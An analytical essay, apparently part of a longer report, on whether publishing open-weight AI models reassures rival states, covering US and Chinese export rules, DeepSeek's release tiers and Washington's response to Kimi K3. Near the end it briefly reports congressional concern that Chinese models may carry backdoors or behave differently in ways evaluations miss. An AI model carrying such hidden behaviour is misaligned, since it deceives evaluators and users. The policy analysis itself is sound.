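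Averages can also hide a large gap in one important skill. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July. But in the British and American tests on Chrome's software, it never reached the most serious outcome, while the leading American models reached it in about half the cases.

A model that is months behind can still do a lot. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's research, includes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 attacked the Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes the code of Firefox's security fixes before the updated browser reaches users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A rival with only the published model would have a serious tool, though a weaker one than its opponent's.

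At the current pace, a lead of three or even six months looks far too small for a decisive strategic advantage, especially over a country with nuclear weapons. The same lead could become decisive if AI begins to speed up its own development. If the doubling time fell to one month, a three-month lag would mean an eightfold gap. Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could be decisive depends on such an acceleration.

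### Models the public cannot use

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on software without a person's help. The company did not sell it to the public but gave it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to the Anthropic report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic has an interest in describing its model as powerful, but outside tests support the claim. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in building exploits. The British institute counts it, along with GPT-5.5, among the biggest jumps it has seen since it began testing in 2023.

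Mythos Preview led only briefly. It scored 165 on Epoch's hacking index, three points more than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI put on sale the same month. By October, GLM-5.3 was within five points of it, and two closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had overtaken it with 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. Fasano and colleagues, who announced Mythos Preview, described GLM-5.3 as having similar strengths about five months later.

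A five-month lag is still long enough to matter. A list of 10,000 unrepaired flaws would be as useful to an army as to the engineers who repair them, and a foreign government could not easily check who had seen it. The Trump administration restricted foreigners' access in June, so their access depended on Washington as well as on the company.

Unreleased models have since produced a result of more obvious interest to spies. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing these models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

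Three days earlier, American security agencies had said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). But the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. This cryptography rests on different mathematics and does not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

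For an unknown period, two American companies and the US government knew of flaws in encryption that other countries were using. This is the closest documented case to what a rival fears from a withheld model. The NSA warned that adversaries already store encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and an American agency could do the same.

The disclosure is also evidence against the idea that the United States was hoarding the discovery, since a state that wanted to exploit the weaknesses would hardly encourage the whole world to stop using the affected encryption. Still, other governments learned of the weaknesses only when the US government and the companies chose to tell them. Outsiders also can't work out how far ahead the unreleased models are, because the companies haven't disclosed the dates. Raschka's method has the same limitation, as he acknowledges, because laboratories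 may reach a score privately well before they release anything.

There is little evidence of withheld Chinese models. Public sources describe short delays in publishing weights, but no Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview and no secret model much stronger than the ones on sale. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Zhipu delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the risk of hacking. That delay lasted at most about five weeks. Moonshot took twelve days to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The weights of GLM-5.4 are taking longer, but subscribers, which could include foreign governments, can already use the model.

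Every developer has to finish and test a model before releasing it, so Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, though nobody outside knows how long they keep them. Chinese developers compete hard for attention and are short of chips, so a company would give up a lot by leaving its best model unused. They are therefore unlikely to hold a large reserve of unreleased commercial models. This reasoning applies less to a government project that did not need customers. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a huge state effort to build AGI, but that was in 2025, and they were looking for a very large project.

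American developers talk about their withheld models much more, perhaps because they have more of them or because they gain from announcing them. The number of announcements is therefore not a reliable measure of what each country holds.

### More copies of the same model

Liang Wenfeng put China's compute at five percent of the United States' total. That is one executive's estimate, and compute is hard to count from outside. But even if China had twice as much as he thought, the United States would still have ten times as much as China.

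A government can run one copy of a very large model without an enormous data centre. Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights would fit on 15 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, plus a few more for the text being processed. The licence would not prevent this either, because Moonshot's conditions for commercial users do not apply to an organisation that uses K3 internally, according to the trade publication TechInformed.

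The difference matters when a country wants to run thousands of copies. Suppose an American agency set aside 36,000 of these chips. At 18 chips per copy, it could run 2,000 copies of K3. By Liang's figure, the same share of China's compute would be 1,800 chips, enough for 100 copies. If both countries wanted to search 2,000 programs for flaws, and one copy needed a day to search each program, the Americans would finish in one day and the Chinese in 20. The American advantage would be much smaller in work where each step depends on the one before, because extra copies would have to wait for earlier steps to finish.

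Better small models reduce the advantage of having more compute for any fixed level of ability. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A country with little compute can therefore cheaply run models about as capable as last year's best. But a country with more compute can still run many more copies of them.

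Compute also affects who can train the next model, but less strictly than one might expect. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its estimate for GPT-5, released in August 2025, is about 6.6 × 10²⁵, which it labels speculative. K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's general index and GPT-5 scored 150. If the estimates are right, Moonshot used about an eleventh of the compute to come close to the score of a model released almost six months earlier. Later developers can use better methods, some of which the leaders have published.

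But the leader can use those methods too, and with more chips. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could also pull clearly ahead in some areas by training models directly on user feedback. To do this well, a company needs many users and the chips to serve them.

What a release signals depends on how much compute the releasing country has relative to others. If an American company published the best model in the world, the United States could still run about twenty times as much of it as China could, on Liang's estimate. A United States seeking dominance would therefore give up less by allowing that release than China would by allowing the release of an equally good model. China lacks this advantage over the United States but has it over most other countries, so a Brazilian or Indonesian official could download every Chinese model and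 still worry about how many more copies China could run.

### Proving that nothing stronger exists

A published model shows only the minimum that its developer can do. Further releases raise that minimum but never set a maximum, and they reveal nothing about other laboratories in the same country. Even a company that also published its code and training data might have other, unpublished work. A state that has no stronger model therefore cannot prove this by publishing more.

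Outsiders can still make a hidden model less likely by looking for the people needed to build it and the chips needed to train it. The most useful places to check are therefore laboratories and data centres.

Some laboratories already admit outside evaluators. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, using evidence that the public could not see. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The two sides had agreed METR could disclose such redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. Much of the redacted evidence was also ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain how to interpret it.

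The public can learn much more about what goes on inside a company from an assessment like this than from another open-weight release. The assessment is less useful to a rival government. Chinese officials would have to trust an American nonprofit's account of an American company, with most of the best evidence missing. If they asked to send their own experts, Anthropic's reason for redacting would apply much more strongly, because those experts would come from a country whose companies compete with Anthropic. Even inspectors who saw everything in one laboratory would not know what another laboratory was doing.

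Checks on compute would depend less on the laboratories' cooperation. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need land, power and cooling. If inspectors knew how many advanced chips a country had and how long they had been running, they could calculate the largest model it could have trained. A state might then be able to show that it could not have carried out a secret training run above a certain size.

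The limit would loosen as methods improved. Inspectors who took GPT-5's compute as the minimum needed for GPT-5's abilities would have missed Kimi K2.5, because Moonshot needed much less. They would have to keep lowering the threshold, and smaller runs are easier to hide among ordinary work. A data centre's power consumption does not show whether its chips are serving customers or training a secret model. To tell, inspectors would need records from the chips or access to the people who run them.

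Checks on laboratories and compute would work better together. An inventory of chips could reveal an undeclared site, and staff at declared sites could explain how their chips had been used. A country that accepted both checks would find it very hard to hide a project that used a large share of its compute. A small team with an important new method would be much harder to find, and on Bostrom's account that team might matter most if it could get enough chips later.

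## Whether the state or the firm decides to publish

Companies, not governments, publish the leading open-weight models. American officials can learn about China's intentions from a Moonshot release only if they know whether Beijing could have stopped it, and whether Beijing knew what Moonshot was doing and chose not to interfere. Chinese officials have the same problem when Meta or Amazon publishes a model. If the government had no say, or wasn't paying attention, the release is evidence only about the company.

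### How much a government's permission reveals

Suppose a company wants to publish a model for reasons that have nothing to do with whether its government seeks to dominate other states. Let *q* be the probability that officials review the release beforehand and could block it. If they do review it, a benign government allows the release with probability *b*, and a government seeking dominance allows it with probability *d*. By Bayes' rule, a rival that sees the weights published should multiply its odds that the government is benign by:

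(1 − *q* + *qb*) / (1 − *q* + *qd*)

Let *b* be 0.9 and *d* be 0.3. If officials review one release in ten, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.06. A rival that had thought the two kinds of government equally likely would put the chance of a benign one at about 52 percent. If officials review every release, the factor is 3 and the chance rises to 75 percent.

State review makes a release good evidence about the state only if officials made a real decision about a model worth keeping. Even a government seeking dominance would have little reason to block a model too weak to affect anyone's security, so *d* would be almost as high as *b* and the factor would stay close to 1. If officials approve every application automatically, the factor is exactly 1.

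If Webster is right that the Chinese government could stop releases, the main uncertainty about China is how closely officials look at a model and how valuable they think it is. DeepSeek's R1 may have surprised Beijing in January 2025 as much as it surprised investors. By the summer of 2026, it was no longer plausible that the strongest Chinese releases were taking Beijing by surprise.

### Beijing's meetings with developers

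In June and early July 2026, Chinese officials met leading AI companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai), to discuss restricting foreign access to their best models. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, also sent officials. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, is based on three unnamed sources. The talks covered both closed and more open models, including some unreleased ones. The sources said that any limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether or when they would take effect.

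Officials also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under China's national security law and restricting who may fund AI startups. Later that month the Financial Times reported that the ministry was consulting chip companies as well as AI developers. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), the possible controls extended to training data and chip designs.

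Two of Reuters' sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos to exploit flaws in Chinese software. Officials with that fear almost certainly see the value of having such a model themselves. The talks are therefore some evidence against the idea that Beijing permits open releases because it has never considered restricting them.

Beijing had also shown that it would interfere in the industry over matters it considered important. In April it ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup with Chinese founders, and in June it tightened its control over overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data. These measures concerned the ownership of companies and technology rather than published weights. But if the government can undo a large foreign company's completed acquisition, it can presumably stop a domestic company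 from publishing weights.

Alibaba's conduct that July is more informative than Moonshot's. Reuters does not name Moonshot among the companies at the meetings, so Moonshot may have published Kimi K3 without knowing exactly what officials had in mind. Alibaba attended, and in the same month it decided to publish the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max, after keeping the previous version closed. Its managers must have thought the government would accept this. Officials knew the company and were already considering limits on models of this kind.

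At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts proposed a more systematic arrangement with three tiers, which a journal of the Supreme People's Court later summarized. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, while more advanced technologies would need a security review. The most sensitive frontier models could not be released to the public, or could be used only within China. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* stresses that the proposal was unofficial and that the government had decided nothing when the talks became public.

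Under such a scheme, every open-weight model would be one that the state had judged safe to release. American officials could study dozens of them and learn nothing about the top-tier models, except perhaps that they existed.

### Announcement No. 48

Part of this discussion became a draft rule on October 16, 2026, when the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026) lists 23 of them under AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The others concern biomedicine and solar panels. The public had until November 15 to comment.

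Companies may not export technologies on the catalogue's prohibited list, but they may export those on its restricted list if they get a licence. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on the state's key sensitive data. It would also prohibit exporting AI agents that serve national defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work, and AI systems for generating malicious code and changing its form. Companies would need a licence to export technology for AI-assisted searching for software flaws.

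A state would most plausibly build a decisive capability with models trained on secret data and agents made for its armed forces. The draft would prohibit China from exporting either, whatever its commercial developers published. Most governments would refuse to export them, so the prohibition is not a sign of unusual ambition. But the rules would allow China to combine a generous policy on commercial weights with a closed military programme.

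Press reports gave three thresholds for controlling a large model: 10²⁶ operations of training compute, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten. If these reports are right, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would have exceeded the second threshold. The compute threshold would cover far fewer models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about a seventeenth of that compute, and even its speculative estimate for GPT-5 is below the threshold. A ranking would cover an unusually efficient model that was below the other two thresholds, but someone would have to decide which ranking to use, and a model could leave the top ten because competitors released better ones.

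On the day the draft appeared, a commerce ministry spokesperson said the controls would depend on whether restricted technology moved from China to another country (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, Xinhua). The treatment of a restricted model would therefore depend on how it reached the foreign user.

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
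| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| As newly published weights | Automatic licence |
| As weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Installed on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Installed on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary export licence |

The controls no longer apply once a model's weights are public, so the government could use them to keep a model in the country only at its first release. Under the draft, the ministry intends to issue automatic licences at that point, almost as soon as a company files.

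Alibaba would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted closed model on a Jakarta bank's servers, but it would get a licence automatically if it released the same weights to the whole world. These rules make little sense as a way to keep a dangerous capability from a rival. They make more sense if Beijing wants to stop particular foreign buyers from acquiring private technology but values the popularity of Chinese open models. The spokesperson did say that the exception was meant to support an open-source ecosystem.

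Those who think China isn't hoarding AI can fairly cite this exception. The ministry spent months considering limits on open models, then wrote a draft that made them easier to export than privately transferred ones. That draft is better evidence about the state than any company's release. But an automatic licence doesn't show whether a government has benign aims or would stop a more powerful model, because the officials who issue it make no decision about the particular model. Beijing could also remove the exception without changing how it treats APIs or models already published.

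The draft does not settle how the exception would apply to prohibited technology. A company presumably could not get an automatic licence for something it may not export at all. But a strong general model can write malicious code if someone removes its safeguards. Officials could read the prohibition as covering specialised attack systems but not most open-weight models. They could also read it broadly enough to stop almost any frontier release, while still truthfully describing their open-source policy as permissive.

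The spokesperson also promised extra help with technology exports for cooperation among members of WAICO, the Chinese-led AI organization. The October draft falls well short of the selective access that Kotasthane and colleagues thought might come, since anyone can download published weights. But it shows that officials were already considering treating countries differently.

### Registration before the final rules

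One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register a listed technology with the ministry before exporting it. The duty also covers exports that had begun but not finished by October 16. It applies in four cases:

- The company transfers ownership of the technology abroad.
- It licenses technology from China for use abroad.
- The technology's owner or controller in China becomes a foreign entity.
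- The ministry specifically tells the company to register.

The ministry wants to know the technology's exporter, recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. Those questions suit a contract with one foreign buyer much better than a file on Hugging Face. Still, at least two Chinese developers seem to have registered their open releases. On October 22 a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), which relays the report, goes too far in calling this an approval, because the announcement requires companies to register but gives the ministry no new power to refuse.

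Registration makes it harder for officials to claim they did not know about a release. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, nineteen days after the registration requirement took effect, and the model was surely among the world's ten best by most rankings. If the reported top-ten threshold is right and Moonshot followed the rule, the ministry was notified that a Chinese company was about to publish a model close to the American frontier, and it let the release go ahead. That would be some of the best evidence so far that Beijing knowingly tolerates the publication of strong models.

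It would still be limited evidence. Officials may have considered the release briefly or at length, and may have been glad to see it embarrass American companies that charge for comparable models. K3.1 Pro was also close to the frontier but not beyond it, so a government that planned to keep a decisive model for itself could have allowed this release without giving up much.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

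On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published its own conditions for releasing weights. The 12-page policy summary restates the company's commitment to open weights but requires separate approvals for offering a model through a service and for publishing its weights. DeepSeek might therefore sell access to a model while keeping the weights private. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that the policy has been described as China's first frontier AI risk policy written specifically for open-weight distribution.

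DeepSeek will test each model against the strongest model anyone can download and the leading closed models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company classifies each area separately, so a high overall ranking does not determine the result. A model that is mediocre at most things but exceptional at hacking would face the stricter rules for hacking.

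L1, the lowest tier, covers models weaker than the strongest open-weight model in the relevant area. DeepSeek can offer them as a service and publish the weights after its standard checks. Its V4 Pro would probably have qualified for L1, judging by Concordia AI's assessment.

A model belongs in L2 if it equals or beats the strongest open-weight model but is weaker than the best closed models. DeepSeek must then compare the model's risks with a set of red lines, or thresholds for unacceptable harm. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), published on the technology site Zhidx, explains the other conditions. The company must add safeguards, preferring those that still work after release, and test the model without the protections in its own service. It must also consider releasing the model in stages and get explicit approval from its ethics committee.

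L3 covers models that equal or surpass the closed frontier in at least one area. DeepSeek will publish their weights only if the analysis shows that the remaining risk is safely below the red lines, with the margin recorded internally. The committee must approve these releases too. DeepSeek could therefore still publish a model that matched the best American systems at hacking if it judged that the remaining risk was far enough below the red lines.

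L3 models would matter most to the United States. American officials can already use closed models stronger than anything in L1 or L2, so those releases add little to American capabilities. The first L3 model might give them a capability that no American company sells. DeepSeek's promise to keep publishing is therefore firmest for the models that would reassure Washington least. A country without access to the best American models has more to gain from L2, so it should find the policy much more encouraging.

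The boundaries between the tiers also shift as other companies publish models. If Moonshot releases a better hacking model, a DeepSeek model that was in L2 the day before may fall into L1, where DeepSeek no longer needs its committee's approval to publish it. The policy partly guards against the resulting series of small steps by requiring DeepSeek to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. It is unclear how much weight the company will give to the cumulative figure.

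On paper, DeepSeek alone decides whether to publish. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from teams such as management, safety, legal affairs and product development, and it may invite outside experts. DeepSeek's red lines draw on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. Its criteria concern misuse and loss of control, not whether China should keep a lead over the United States.

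Outsiders would find it hard to verify that independence. Once the export rules are final, a restricted DeepSeek model might need approval from both the company's committee and the ministry. If DeepSeek kept an L3 model private, it could truthfully cite its safety policy even if officials had also told it not to publish. DeepSeek promises to explain its reasons in the documentation of each model it releases. But it has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin, and its thresholds depend on expert judgment rather than fixed numbers.

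DeepSeek took the document down almost at once, which is another reason not to rely on the policy. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the news site Guancha (观察者网), reported that the document had disappeared from the company's website by December 4, though other people had saved copies. DeepSeek may only have wanted to correct it. Rivals should be slow to treat the removal as a change of policy or the three tiers as a commitment.

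Guancha adds that Alibaba and Tencent have announced measures to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models because of the risks of open release. If they weaken only the published versions, foreigners will get models that are worse at hacking than the ones the companies keep, and the Chinese state could ask for the originals. Observers abroad would then find it hard to tell this precaution from hoarding.

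### The American exemption for published weights

The United States faced the same choice earlier and at first did not restrict open weights. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued an export rule known as the diffusion framework, which mainly controlled advanced chips but also covered the weights of some powerful AI models. Caixin Global (2025) explains that the rule exempted advanced open-source models because officials thought their economic and social benefits outweighed the danger. Under the rule, Washington also claimed authority over some models that foreign developers had made using American chips.

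The exemption shows that American officials had considered open weights and decided not to restrict them. But their stated reason was unrelated to reassuring China, and a government that wanted to dominate others could have made the same exemption for the same reason while the strongest models remained closed. As in the Chinese draft, a company needed permission to send certain weights privately to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for everyone.

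Chinese officials could easily have studied the American approach. In May 2025 the Chinese government think tank 赛迪智库 published *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), a translation of the American framework. It notes that the framework's model controls applied to certain advanced closed weights. The translators said they hoped it would help the relevant government departments. The framework's similarity to the October 2026 draft may be a coincidence, since any government that likes open source but fears technology transfer could arrive at much the same rule.

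The Trump administration announced that month that it was rescinding the framework. Its AI action plan calls for open models, so Amazon's Ergo and Meta's Muse Spark Open fit official policy. But they are poor evidence of American restraint, because both trailed closed American models that the government could also use. Meta used its own risk thresholds to decide whether Muse Spark Open was safe enough to publish.

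### The June order on Mythos and Fable

The American government acted very quickly when a model worried it more. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the risk intelligence company RANE (2026). Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The administration feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere might misuse American AI.

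Washington lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but in early July only certain trusted American organizations could use Mythos, which is designed for cybersecurity work. By September, anyone could use Fable 5.1. In November, Anthropic made Fable 5.2 generally available and let organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research apply for Mythos 5.2.

The order has two plausible readings. If Washington mainly feared misuse, it makes sense to have restored Fable once the model had better safeguards. If Washington wanted to keep an offensive advantage, it could still have restored Fable, because the safeguards limited the abilities most useful to a foreign army. Restricting Mythos to American organizations fits both motives, though it gave foreign defenders good reason to feel abandoned.

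Either way, a rival can learn more about the American state from the episode than from Ergo. The episode involved some of the strongest models available, and officials intervened even though doing so cut off paying customers around the world. Washington has shown that it will interfere when it sees a serious security risk, which suggests that when it permits a less capable American release, it is at least partly choosing to do so.

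The order worked because the weights were on servers that Anthropic controlled. A state that wants to keep control over open-weight models has to intervene before release, either by warning the company informally or by requiring a licence.

### The effect of a real licensing system

Licensing would make it much easier to attribute a release to the state if officials examined each application and could refuse it. In the earlier calculation, reviewing every release instead of one in ten raised the factor from 1.06 to 3. If the Chinese ministry approved a world-leading model after months of argument about its military value, American officials would have a much better reason to revise their view of Beijing than they have when Moonshot uploads a model.

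They would also have someone to ask about it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters report, notes that in September the two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. China could use such contacts to explain why it had approved one model and refused another. It would have to reveal something about its security concerns, and American officials would still need reasons to believe the explanation.

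But licensing would also make it easier for the state to stop publication when it mattered most. Suppose Beijing approved twenty models, each a few months behind the best American system, and then a Chinese company built one that could give China a decisive advantage. Beijing could refuse to license it. A government that had planned this from the start would have approved the first twenty as readily as one that wanted to share.

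Beijing could probably already stop a release by calling Moonshot's managers and telling them not to publish, so a licensing law would add less power than it seems to. But the law would make that power easier to use. Stopping a release today might mean an unusual confrontation with a well-known company that has promised its users the weights. Under a licensing system, an official could ask for another round of tests, and the company might decide not to apply at all.

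A rival would then have to interpret every missing release as well as every published one. Suppose a company publishes a new model 80 percent of the time if nobody stops it, and *b* and *d* keep their earlier values. A missing release multiplies the odds of a dominating government by about 1.2 when officials review one release in ten, and by 2.7 when they review every release. In the second case, a rival that started at even odds would put the probability of a dominating government at 73 percent after one missing release.

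If every release needed the state's approval after a serious review, published models would be more reassuring, but officials abroad could also find an ordinary delay more frightening. Zhipu's delay in publishing the weights of GLM-5.4 currently implies little about Beijing, whether the company's real reason is safety or sales. Under licensing, the same delay might persuade American officials that China had begun to keep its best models for itself.

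A government could reduce this danger by announcing its refusals and explaining them, so that rivals did not have to guess why a model was missing. It could also agree in advance, preferably with its rivals, on the risks that would justify a refusal. Neither step would bind it if a decisive model appeared, but others would see a sudden departure from an agreed procedure, perhaps early enough to respond.

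The October draft would not create this kind of system for open weights. Under its automatic licence, the ministry would learn of a release but would not have to judge whether China would lose too much by giving the model away. That is convenient for developers and helps officials monitor the industry. A rival would learn more about what Beijing would do with a model far ahead of everyone else's if the ministry began examining open releases seriously and then approved one it had good reason to withhold.

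## How rival governments have read published models

A release can reassure a rival only if the rival's officials take it as a sign of restraint. Kimi K3 is a good test of whether they do, because it came close to the best American models and several parts of the US government responded within days.

Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, 2026 and posted the weights on July 27. Between those dates, the legal and security site Lawfare noted that independent rankings already put the model near the top. It was third on Artificial Analysis's index, second on the Vals AI index and first on a leaderboard for front-end code. Moonshot itself said K3 still trailed the most powerful proprietary models. According to Scientific American, the company stopped taking new subscribers after three days because demand exceeded its compute.

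### Eleven days in Washington

On July 20, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that K3 had revived efforts to effectively ban Chinese open models. Its unnamed sources described four ideas from 2025. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which restricts American companies' dealings with listed foreign organisations. Security officials considered a public warning about Chinese AI. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Commerce also drafted rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against the models. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four ideas, but some of those officials had left the government by the time K3 appeared.

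Officials who spoke publicly that week were more careful about open weights. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, defending open development while condemning "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". The administration accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, that is, training its own model on Fable's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when distillation amounted to theft. A White House official also alleged that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, though Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan (2026), in *White House*.

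In the remarks Axios quoted, officials complained about theft and did not discuss what the promised release might show about China's wider intentions. An official who believed the accusation would have good reason to give Beijing little credit for the release, since a company that copied its model's abilities from Anthropic gives up less of its own work by publishing the model.

All of this happened before anyone could download K3. Officials were reacting to the model's quality and low price, and to Moonshot's promise to release the weights. A closed K3 would probably have drawn the same accusations of theft. But it would have taken fewer customers from American developers, because many American companies won't send their data to Chinese servers. If anything, the plan to publish made K3 more worrying to Washington.

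The British and American testing institutes reported on July 23 that K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. This might have reassured officials who feared Chinese cyberattacks, but nothing in Axios's account suggests that it softened the threats of sanctions.

Commentators went further than the officials. On the Trivium China Podcast, Kendra Schaefer said she saw "a lot of angst" in Washington but no real strategy, and she thought Bessent was looking for grounds to act against Chinese models. Her colleague Andrew Polk imagined a Chinese open model causing trouble for computer networks around the world. He said people would assume the Chinese Communist Party had done it on purpose, and he called that a war waiting to happen. Schaefer agreed, and thought China would avoid such an accident at all costs. This is speculation, but it describes how an open release could make preventive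 action more likely, because Beijing might be blamed even if someone else had misused the weights.

### Propaganda, hidden flaws and dependence

American suspicion of Chinese open models began well before K3. HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report* summarises the April 2025 report on DeepSeek, which had published its weights, by the House committee on China. The committee opened with a warning that the American lead in AI was probably about three months, not the 18 months often cited. A strong release shows rivals how capable the publisher is, which can frighten them even if the publisher means no harm.

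The committee also accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China and of covertly changing its answers to match party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. The data complaint mainly concerns DeepSeek's own service, not copies that a company runs itself, but the propaganda complaint also applies to the weights, since training can give a model a political slant. Users who notice the slant can try to remove it by fine-tuning.

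One of Axios's sources described a push within the government to draw attention to possible backdoors, meaning hidden features that would let an outsider misuse a model. On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the committee on China raised a similar concern in a joint report after a seven-month investigation. They found that Chinese models may behave differently from others in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. These lawmakers could inspect the models but worried about what an inspection would miss, whereas supporters of open weights expect a rival to be reassured by being able to inspect a model.

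The most important finding for reassurance in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) is that open-weight distribution is a deliberate Chinese strategy "to expand global dependence". In the subtitle, the committees' chairmen accuse China of trying to get American companies "addicted". They cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and quote researchers at a Chinese state academy on combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The chairmen compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace that equipment.

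The companies under investigation had ordinary business reasons for using the models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used them for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The committees themselves found that American developers offered no open-weight model at the price and performance the market wanted.

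The chairmen draw little distinction between Chinese companies and the Chinese state, writing that the developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". They also cite Beijing's reported talks about limiting foreign access as a sign that the terms are already getting worse. On this reading, China creates dependence by publishing weights and exploits it by stopping. Kotasthane and colleagues also expect China to share first and restrict later, so the suspicion has some basis. But a government that thinks this way will not be reassured whether China keeps publishing weights or stops.

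The chairmen fear that Chinese models will spread too widely, and seem less worried that China will build a superintelligence and keep it. Their foreword describes America as racing to build "Super Intelligence" and Beijing as using stolen technology to close the gap. Other American warnings have the same emphasis. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans warned Trump about China's growing dominance and urged him to support low-cost American models. In June, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argued that widespread use of Chinese AI gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

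These readers fear that China might come to dominate by publishing its models. A release can be good evidence that a state is not hoarding AI and still increase this fear.

### What became law or policy

The clearest legal restriction is narrow and predates K3. The annual defence act for 2026 prohibits American intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek, as Tech Policy Press reported when Congress was about to pass the act. CSET's ETO project, which tracks AI laws, confirms that the act was signed into law in December 2025.

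Efforts to go further have mostly stalled. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Axios's sources thought a listing would in effect stop Americans from using a laboratory's models without a licence. This is doubtful, because Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in July even though, as the House committees note, Zhipu is on the list.

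In August the White House settled on a voluntary framework that lets companies submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework is not to be interpreted as restricting open models after release. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for K3 or Alibaba's Qwen, and that officials were still negotiating separately over restrictions on Chinese models.

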